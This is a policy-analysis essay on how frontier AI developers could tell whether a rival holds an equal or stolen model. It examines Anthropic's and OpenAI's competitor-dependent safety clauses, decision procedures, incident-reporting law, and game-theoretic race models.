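Companies' own safety reports can cover models that no outsider has used, but they come late. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days later. By then the information was older than the three-month gap Raschka found between the best open-weight and closed models.

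The reports may also contain weak evidence. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of the model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field. That reasoning works for a model with many users, but if a company keeps a model secret, a lack of public reports is almost no evidence of what it can do.

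Evaluators who work inside a company can learn far more. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published within about a week of finishing. But Anthropic's redactions keep most of the key evidence from other developers, who would need it to judge Anthropic's position.

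One organization with this access at several companies could get around the problem by telling all of them whether any had a clear lead, without revealing the data behind the answer. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators access, and according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will come from several organizations. If its main competitors did the same, Anthropic might get the kind of evidence its lead commitment requires. However, the evaluators could not vouch for the capabilities of a company that denied them access.

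### Former employees and intelligence agencies

People who change jobs often know about models that their old employer has not released. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California courts generally do not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But a recruit's knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave, and it may cover only one team's work. Trade secret law also limits what they can pass on. A developer that cited a new hire as evidence could be sued, so what recruits know is more likely to influence executives' private guesses than to support a public claim that a trigger has been met.

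Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit informants, so they may be the only outsiders able to find a model that its holder wants to hide. Their public statements are usually much more general. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). No developer could apply a clause based on such a warning. A private briefing might name a particular rival, but OpenAI's clause requires it to share its justification for weakening safeguards, and it could not share classified information. An agency may also delay a briefing for months to protect its source.

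### Measuring one's own progress

To know how far ahead it is, a developer must also know how good its own models are and how fast they are improving. This is hard. Anthropic admitted to investors in its prospectus that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. It also warns there, Zinner reports, that it may become unaware of some of what is happening as Claude does more of its research.

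Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's pace of progress. Its main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Public data would have been more misleading. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

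This uncertainty makes it hard to say whether a rival will "soon" catch up. Suppose a rival is four months behind Larch, which is still improving at the old rate. The rival will catch up in about two months if it is improving 2.9 times as fast as Larch, but it will need more than three years if it is improving only 1.1 times as fast.

### Why a stolen model leaves few of these traces

To train its own frontier model, a company has to buy chips, hire researchers and run a long training job, and it usually sells the result. If it steals a model instead, it can have an equally capable one without doing any of this.

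A thief needs far fewer chips to run a stolen model than to train one like it. Suppose training took 10²⁶ operations, and the finished model uses 2 trillion operations to write each token, a word or part of a word. A thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second all year, would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the training run. Reading documents and using chips inefficiently would add to this, but even ten times as much would be less than a third of the training run. A thief could easily hide that much computing among its ordinary work. Rivals could still use estimates of the thief's computing power to help judge how many copies it could run and how quickly it could train a successor, but they could no longer use them to judge how good its best model was.

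Estimates based on talent fail for a similar reason. A company with a competent engineering team can run stolen weights even if it has few experienced researchers and no important results, so a developer might reasonably expect little from it and be wrong. Only a few employees would need to know where the model came from, so anyone the developer hired from the company would probably know nothing about the theft.

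If the thief uses the model only internally, outsiders have no product to benchmark. If it sells a slightly weaker version, the product may look like ordinary progress. McCandlish's disclosure makes that explanation more believable, since it shows that a company can build frontier models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. Tests of whether one model derives from another might reveal the theft, but outsiders usually need access to the thief's model to run them. Risk reports and evaluators are no better at revealing it, because a thief would leave the model out of its reports and keep evaluators away from it.

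Finding nothing can therefore mislead a developer. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has secretly trained a model equal to Larch's, and a 5 percent chance that it has stolen a copy of Larch's model. Larch expects its usual sources to reveal a trained model 80 percent of the time but a stolen one only 10 percent of the time. If Larch finds nothing, the chance of a secretly trained model falls to about 1 percent (0.05 × 0.2 / 0.955), while the chance of a stolen one barely changes, from 5 percent to 4.7 percent (0.05 × 0.9 / 0.955). Larch should then be more confident that its rival has not trained an equal model, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the rival has stolen one.

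## Who decides that a clause applies, and who must be told

Because the evidence is so patchy, the outcome depends heavily on who judges it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, that is mainly the chief executive, whose advisers can object but usually can't block a decision. Outsiders may not be told when a company decides that a clause does not apply.

### The decision path at OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework has no separate procedure for the marginal-risk clause, so a proposal to adjust safeguards would presumably go through the usual process. Staff would submit evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, which would make a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

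Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can decide without the group, because the group cannot "filibuster". A chief executive who wanted to relax safeguards could therefore do so against the group's advice, or without asking for it.

OpenAI's board is the main check on its leadership. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. But OpenAI promises the committee only "visibility into processes", not notice before a decision, so directors might learn of an adjustment at about the same time as the public.

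Stopping something dangerous takes much less authority than loosening a safeguard. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August 2026, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It makes sense to let staff pause a run and to require a senior decision to loosen a safeguard, though it would be better if that decision also needed someone else's consent.

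OpenAI's framework does not assign anyone to rigorously confirm what a rival has built. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. Evidence about a rival's secret model would almost certainly fall under that exception. Any employee can report a suspected violation, but employees who haven't seen the evidence would find it hard to report that it was misjudged.

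OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside. They might be able to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards had become weaker, but they would have no special knowledge of the rival's safeguards.

The Charter does not specify who decides whether the promise to stop and assist applies. Only the board, which is bound by its terms with the attorneys general, could realistically make a decision that large.

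### The decision path at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. GovAI notes that the company committed in the policy's first version to appointing one. Under the current version, the officer approves relevant training and release decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer would therefore decide what the undefined terms in Appendix A mean, such as "soon" and "a significant lead".

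The officer and the chief executive must both approve each Risk Report and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and colleagues' criticisms of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must also approve a decision to proceed, but only if marginal risk plays a major role in it. Someone first has to judge whether the role is major, and the officer decides questions of interpretation.

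The three commitments in Appendix A have no approval rule of their own. The officer and the chief executive can conclude that Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead without the board's agreement, though the board could presumably overrule them under ordinary company law. They don't have to publish that conclusion. Anthropic has to discuss competitors in a Risk Report only when it relies partly on marginal risk, and even then it does not have to state whether any of the three scenarios applies.

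Even a decision that Anthropic does report could take months to become public. A report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and reports can be up to six months apart. If Anthropic ended a delay the day after one report's coverage date, outsiders might wait about seven months for an official explanation, unless a new model required a separate analysis sooner.

More people can see the reasoning inside Anthropic than inside OpenAI. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the full text. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member.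 In March 2026, Anthropic also published a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which seems useful for clauses this vague.

Outside reviewers read some Risk Reports too. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewer. About once a year, a separate firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not judge the substance of decisions. It could find that a report came out late, but would have no reason to ask whether Anthropic really lacked evidence of a lead.

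The companies differ in who can remove a clause. Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow its standard decision process, so the chief executive can approve them after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect, while OpenAI makes no such commitment for its framework.

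### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

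Both companies keep their competitor-dependent clauses outside the documents they use to comply with SB 53, so the law may not make those clauses enforceable. OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, leaves out the marginal-risk clause. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it meets such laws through separate compliance frameworks. The 30-day rule would probably not apply if either company deleted a clause. It is also unclear whether the rule would apply if a company used a clause, because acting on a policy does not change its text.

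Another part of SB 53 is more relevant here. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement, in any setting, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If OpenAI loosened its biology safeguards while telling customers they were as strong as ever, it could be breaking the law even though the clause itself is voluntary.

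SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not retaliate. An engineer who thought the company had no real evidence about its rival could therefore report this outside the company, provided the danger was serious enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and it now contains similar duties to publish a framework and justify material changes. It differs mainly in creating a state office to oversee developers and setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

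The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. They also keep a record of how and why the framework changed. European officials can therefore read more than the public can, but they see only the framework that a company submits for this purpose.

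### Whether a victim must report stolen weights

Frontier developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company finds that a rival has copied its best model but knows of no one who has been hurt, this provision does not require it to report.

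The definition's second gap is that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer. If so, the theft of one of those models might never meet the definition, even if someone used the stolen model to kill people.

Developers' reports are also confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information each year, starting in 2027. The office can pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but has no duty to warn rival developers.

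The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted theft of model weights as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions, including the condition of death or injury, but requires a report within 72 hours.

The EU Code is much stricter. Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which expressly includes the exfiltration (copying out) of its weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The five-day deadline probably applies even if a theft has caused none of the harms, such as death or damage to property, that the AI Act uses to define a serious incident. The Code gives deaths a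 separate deadline of ten days, so the one for stolen weights would have little purpose if it applied only after someone had died. The AI Act also presumes that a model is covered from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. However, EU officials must protect companies' confidential information, so these reports don't normally reach competitors either.

Among these rules, only US securities law normally makes a theft public. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If a company's value depends on its best model, it would be hard to argue that the theft of that model is immaterial. An executive at Alphabet or Microsoft could argue this, because those companies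 earn most of their money in other ways. The rule does not apply to private companies, and it will apply to Anthropic only once the registration of its shares takes effect.

The US attorney general can postpone the filing by certifying that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, a second adds up to 30 more, and in extraordinary circumstances a third adds up to 60 for national security. Together they can delay the filing by 120 days, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can grant more. Epoch AI found this year that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of four months. After a delay that long, anyone might be able to download a model about as good as the stolen one by the time rivals read the filing.

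AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay in public disclosure, and AT&T disclosed the theft in July, 84 days after discovering it.

| The theft | Report to California | Report to the EU, if the victim signed the Code | Public filing in the US, if the victim is listed | Could other developers lawfully remain unaware? |
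|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim has not noticed it | None | None | None | Yes, indefinitely |
| The victim knows, and nobody has been hurt | None | Within five days, confidential | If material; can be delayed 120 days or more | Yes, if the victim is private; otherwise until the filing |
| The victim knows, and someone has died or been injured | Within 15 days, confidential, if the model is above 10²⁶ operations | Within five days, confidential | If material; can be delayed 120 days or more | Yes, as above, unless the harm itself gives it away |

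The duties in the last two rows begin only when the victim discovers the theft, so they slightly reward a company for not looking. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights in its systems as a trap for intruders, and a company with good traps will have more to report than one without them. Developers still have much stronger reasons to look, since they want to stop the thief, but legal duties do little to help uncover thefts.

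Companies do use the freedom to stay silent. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and OpenAI did not consider the breach a threat to national security. Even so, for fifteen months rivals did not know that someone might have information about OpenAI's methods.

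These rules don't stop a victim from warning its competitors privately. The companies have channels for this, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI lists among the sources it may consult about risk. But a company that warned its rivals would reveal that its security had failed and that its lead may be gone, so it would need a good reason to do so.

### When the evidence is classified

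Suppose a US intelligence agency tells OpenAI's chief executive that a foreign company is running a stolen copy of a rival's best model without safeguards. If the copy counts as a system the foreign company has "developed", the condition in the marginal-risk clause would be met. The agency's evidence might be good enough to confirm this, but OpenAI would not be free to explain any of it.

Secrecy would first disrupt the decision itself. Members of the Safety Advisory Group might not have security clearances, in which case the chief executive could not show them the evidence. OpenAI's rules would let the chief executive go ahead without them. The board's committee could still review the decision if some of its members had clearances, which is realistic because Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined it in 2024. But only a handful of people would be able to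 challenge the evidence, even though it came from a single source and the company could not test it.

OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly "that we are making the adjustment", which it could do in one sentence without giving a reason. The clause also requires OpenAI to show that its safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's. That would be much harder to do without revealing who that developer is or how it protects its model.

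Even a vague announcement would reveal that OpenAI was responding to a secret model if every dangerous model known to the public had decent safeguards. Few companies could run such a model, so journalists would soon have a short list of companies that might have it. The thief would also learn that someone had found out, and could move the copy or look for the informant.

So on a strict reading, OpenAI could not use the clause and would have to keep its safeguards as they were. That seems right, since a rival's unreleased model is a weak reason to relax protections against misuse anyway. If the foreign company released the model, its capabilities and safeguards would be much easier to discuss publicly, and OpenAI might no longer need the classified evidence.

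OpenAI's policy gives little support for letting the information influence an ordinary launch decision, because the Safety Advisory Group's review of other companies' models covers only deployed models and "public evidence" of their safeguards. That excludes a secret copy, which isn't deployed, and a classified briefing, which isn't public. OpenAI might still be tempted to do this, since an ordinary launch decision needs no acknowledgement and nobody outside would know if leadership had taken the briefing into account.

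Anthropic would have a different problem, because its lead commitment requires no announcement. Suppose Anthropic was delaying a model under that commitment when an agency told it that a rival had an equally capable model. Anthropic would no longer believe it had a significant lead, so it could end the delay at once. The public would see Anthropic abandon a safety delay without giving a reason, and critics would reasonably suspect commercial pressure.

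If Anthropic justified resuming by marginal risk, it would have to discuss its competitors in the next Risk Report. It can redact the public version for national security, as long as it discloses the redaction and tries to give a brief reason. But it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees, with no exception for classified material, and it could not lawfully give them the agency's evidence. It would probably leave the evidence out of the report and brief a few cleared people separately. Unless members of the board and the trust were among those briefed, they would have to approve the report without knowing the most important fact behind it.

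To protect national security, a developer can redact the documents it publishes under SB 53, if it describes the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years. But it can't give a false explanation. Anthropic could decline to explain why it had ended a delay, but if it falsely said that new tests had shown the model to be safe, it would risk breaking the act's ban on misleading statements.

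Secrecy also makes the clause easier to abuse. A company that wanted to loosen its safeguards could hint at classified evidence that was weak or did not exist, and outsiders could not check. The government might encourage this, for instance if it wanted American companies to move faster. An outsider with a security clearance could read the evidence and confirm publicly that it supported the decision, which would reassure people who trusted that person.

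A time limit would be a better protection because it would eventually let everyone check the company's reason. The securities rule works roughly this way. OpenAI could announce an adjustment immediately, say that it is withholding the reason at a government's request, and commit to restoring its safeguards if it cannot disclose the reason within, say, 120 days. Anthropic could make a similar promise to resume a delay. Neither company's policy contains such a rule.

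## Being wrong about a lead: the two errors and their costs

A developer that cannot see its rivals' best models can misjudge its position in two ways. It has a *false lead* if it believes it is ahead when a rival secretly holds an equal model, and it may then hold a model back for safety while the rival carries on. It has a *missed lead* if it is ahead but believes a rival is level, and it then hurries although it had time to be careful.

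The United States made mistakes close to both of these in the 1950s, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). It underestimated the Soviet satellite program, and President Eisenhower did not prioritize speed in the American one until Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957. It also overestimated the Soviet missile program. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that the Soviets had 4, it had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

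The mistake about satellites ended with a single public launch, while the one about missiles lasted around four years. A rival that is level or ahead usually reveals it eventually, because it wants to use or sell what it has. A rival that is behind has no reason to correct anyone who overestimates it, and Soviet leaders encouraged the American error by boasting about their missile production. Theft reduces this difference, because a company with a stolen model has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

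### How sure a developer should be

Suppose a developer must either delay a model or go ahead with it. Let *p* be the probability that it really has a lead, *F* the cost of delaying without a lead, and *M* the cost of not delaying with one. Each cost is how much worse the mistake is than the right choice would have been. Then:

expected cost of delaying = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of going ahead = *p* × *M*

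Delaying is better when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act as the leader whenever it is more than 50 percent sure that it leads. If a missed lead is three times as bad as a false one, 25 percent is enough. Demanding 90 percent confidence implies that *F* is nine times *M*, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and demanding 95 percent implies that *F* is nineteen times *M*. So a company that promises to delay only on "clear evidence" of a lead, as Anthropic does, implicitly treats a needless delay as much worse than a missed chance to be careful.

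That could be right if a careless rival secretly has an equal model and AI is already speeding up AI research, because a developer that waits three months might then never catch up. But part of *F* is lost sales, which matter a great deal to the company's shareholders but hardly affect the public, who can buy from someone else. A company that sets its evidence standard by its own costs will therefore tend to set it too high.

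*F* also depends on how quickly the developer finds out that it was wrong. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival, which races throughout, catches up, and then it races again. The leader earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. But that firm sees its rival draw level and reacts at once. A developer whose rival has secretly stolen its model doesn't know that its lead is gone, so theft raises *F* as well as the chance of a false lead.

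How sure a developer should be of its lead also depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the first month would let a developer run its most important safety tests, so skipping that month with a lead does 4 units of harm, while waiting without a lead does 1. The developer should then wait if it is more than 20 percent sure of its lead. By the fifth month, the remaining tests might be worth only 1 unit, while further delay without a lead might do 4 units of harm, so the required confidence rises to 80 percent. A developer that was 60 percent sure should begin the delay but end it before the fifth month. On these invented numbers, a policy should require little evidence to start a delay and more to prolong it. Anthropic's lead commitment does the reverse, which makes it hard to trigger short delays that would do little harm.

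### How a possible theft lowers confidence

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Larch, the invented developer, requires 90 percent confidence before it acts as the leader. Its analysts have studied its rivals' products, hiring and computing power, and are 95 percent sure that no rival has come close by its own efforts. If Larch ignores the possibility of theft, it meets its standard and delays.

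Now suppose there was a 10 percent chance that some rival would copy Larch's best model. Larch's security team would detect such a theft 30 percent of the time, it never raises a false alarm, and so far it has raised none. The chance that a theft has happened is still:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.07 / 0.97 ≈ 7.2 percent

Larch leads only if no rival has caught up by research or by theft. If the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened is 0.95 × 0.928, or about 88 percent. Larch no longer meets its standard, and theft accounts for more than half of the remaining doubt.

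Four rivals, each with only a 2.6 percent chance of theft, are enough to make the overall chance 10 percent. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Chance of theft beforehand | Chance of detecting a theft | Chance of theft after no alarm | Confidence in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.2% | 88.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 94.0% |
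| 5% | 30% | 3.6% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 14.9% | 80.9% |

Larch could reach 90 percent confidence that it leads by improving its detection rate to 50 percent, or by making theft harder, so that the prior chance of theft fell to about 7 percent. Better research would not be enough, because a stolen copy of Larch's best model would be just as good as the original. With a 7.2 percent chance of theft, Larch can't be more than 92.8 percent sure of leading. If it required 95 percent, it would first have to build a better model that the thief didn't have.

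Assuming independence probably makes Larch look better than it should. A rival that is falling behind has more reason to steal, so theft may be most likely when the analysts see no close rival.

On the other hand, dropping from 95 to 88 percent matters less than it may seem. If Larch believes that *F* is nine times *M*, then at 88 percent the expected cost is about 1.07 × *M* for delaying and 0.88 × *M* for going ahead, so either choice is defensible. The small difference in confidence has a large effect only because Larch's policy turns a level of confidence into a yes or a no.

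Nobody knows the real detection rate for stolen weights, because nobody can count the thefts that victims never found. The closest evidence comes from ordinary intrusions. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that espionage intrusions investigated in 2025 had lasted a median of 122 days when someone found them, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Mandiant, the Google security firm that investigated them, says victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of all cases, outside organizations told them in 34 percent, and the attackers told them in 14 percent. Unlike an extortionist, a company that secretly runs a stolen model has no reason to announce itself.

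These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found, so they can't confirm the 30 percent in the example, but they suggest how it could arise. Suppose Larch would eventually detect 60 percent of thefts, and half of those detections would take more than 122 days. Four months after a theft, the chance that Larch had noticed it would be 30 percent. If Larch waited long enough for the slower detections and still found nothing, the chance of theft would fall to 4.3 percent and its confidence would rise to 91 percent, but a lead of a few months might be over by then.

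The calculation also gives developers an incentive to overestimate the risk of theft. Under a rule like Larch's, the higher a company's estimate, the less often it has to delay. An executive who would rather not delay could assume a 20 percent chance of theft instead of 5 percent, and outsiders would struggle to prove that wrong. A developer could avoid this by having its security team commit to an estimate before anyone knows which decision will depend on it.

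### Races in which rivals know each other's strength

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that a race can be less safe if everyone knows who is ahead. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams also share a level of *enmity*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

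Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability *μ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. The last row is an exception, because when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners, sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer than if each team knows only its own.

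Armstrong and colleagues did not consider theft, but it can be added to their model. When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and Larch leads by 0.8, Larch chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A rival that secretly copies Larch's AI model can then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster stays at about 20 percent. If both had known that they were level, each would have cut its safety to zero, making a disaster certain. It would be just as dangerous for Larch to lead without realizing it and believe the two were level, since it would give up all its safety to beat a rival that was far behind.

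On these assumptions, a false lead does the public almost no harm and a missed lead does a great deal, so a developer acting for the public should behave as the leader even when it is far from sure that it is. But the result also depends on the optimistic assumptions that the thief wants to avoid a disaster as much as everyone else does, and that only the winner's AI can cause one. A thief that doesn't care, or that removes the model's safeguards, might choose a safety level far below 0.8. And a stolen copy is in reality a second dangerous system from the day of the theft.

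Theft could also change a rival's willingness to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that when the states are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A stolen model would let it catch up very quickly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized the 2013 model by adding luck. In their version, the state with the higher score does not always win. Its chance of winning depends on its advantage *k* and on the *decisiveness* of the race, *m*:

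chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *k*))

With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. When *m* is high, a state with a small advantage is nearly certain to win, so states are tempted to cut safety to gain one.

Revealing capabilities then makes states compete less if they find they are far apart, but makes them cut safety to win if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, because developers then know better what their efforts will achieve. Today's frontier AI seems to fit that description, since companies improve it partly by scaling up known methods. If so, knowing exactly how close they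 all were might not make developers safer.

Two historical cases give this some support. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons from 1979 onward, and its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got, didn't start a race. After the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the United States launched its own satellite within four months. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

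The model fits a secret thief less well because it draws each state's capability independently. A state that knows it is strong can therefore infer that it is probably ahead and can take more precautions. That inference fails after a theft because the copy is exactly as strong as the original. In the version where each state knows only its own capability, the strongest states are the safest, but they would also be the ones most worth stealing from.

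Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety level matters as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each side's safety effort falls by 45 percent, unless it was already at the maximum. It falls because each side bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but controls only half of the risk. A developer that suspected a thief had its model would be in a similar position.

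*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player experiment in which players could develop AI safely or unsafely, and took more risks when they fell behind. A developer that badly overestimates its rivals may react the same way. The effect may not be the same size in companies, which have boards, lawyers and customers that the players lacked, but its direction is plausible.

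### Agreements that nobody can fully check

If rivals agree to hold back, each has to judge whether the others are keeping the agreement. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price could mean that someone has cheated, or just that demand is weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

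In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they fight anyway because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices. In an example with numbers close to those estimated for American railroads in the 1880s, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the level that triggers a price war, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

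Developers that agreed to slow down could face the same choice. If they never reacted to ambiguous signs of cheating, such as an unexplained jump in a rival's benchmark scores, the agreement would not deter cheating. If they did react, they would sometimes race for months in response to cheating that never happened.

However, a secret theft does not meet two of the conditions that Green and Porter's agreement needs. All the firms must watch the same public signal, so that they start and stop competing together, but AI developers mostly have private hints that they can't share. Cheating must also make the bad signal more likely, as extra output does by lowering the price. A thief that runs a stolen model only for its own research may change nothing its rivals can see. If rivals caught 30 percent of thefts and the thief kept what it had gained, the punishment would have to be more than 3.3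 times the gain to deter it, and no punishment would work if they caught none. Developers do have one advantage. The cartel's members could not punish one firm without punishing all of them, but a government that identifies a thief can prosecute or sanction it while the other companies keep to their agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closer to the case of a secret thief. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower fixed speed, *g*. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms are *pacing* if they keep level with safety knowledge, and *racing* if they develop at top speed.

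In one version, each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a lag, *L*, because companies use new models internally before they release them. A firm that secretly races can therefore gain a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival responds. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is six months, that equals three months of development at top speed. Whether the lag ruins the agreement depends on how dangerous racing is:

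- If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag.
- If it is moderate, they can sustain pacing only when the lag is short enough.
- If it is high, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because racing doesn't pay even in secret.

Both firms might still race in any of these cases, since each may race simply because it expects the other to.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers firms that would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will quit first. A firm could then keep taking risks to beat a rival that had already quit, an error much like missing a lead.

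A thief who steals an AI model has more to gain from secrecy than the firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That firm builds its hidden lead gradually, the lead becomes visible after a fixed lag, and hidden progress brings neither profit nor danger until release. A thief gets a finished AI model all at once and may never release it. If the stolen model can automate research, it could also be both useful and dangerous immediately.

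Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the lag and so make pacing easier to sustain. This should help among companies that want their rivals to trust them, but not against one hiding a stolen model. The firms can keep pacing without checking on each other only in the high-danger case. The danger would restrain a thief too, but only if the thief understood it and stood to lose as much from a disaster as the victim.

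## When a rival holds a stolen model and nobody suspects it

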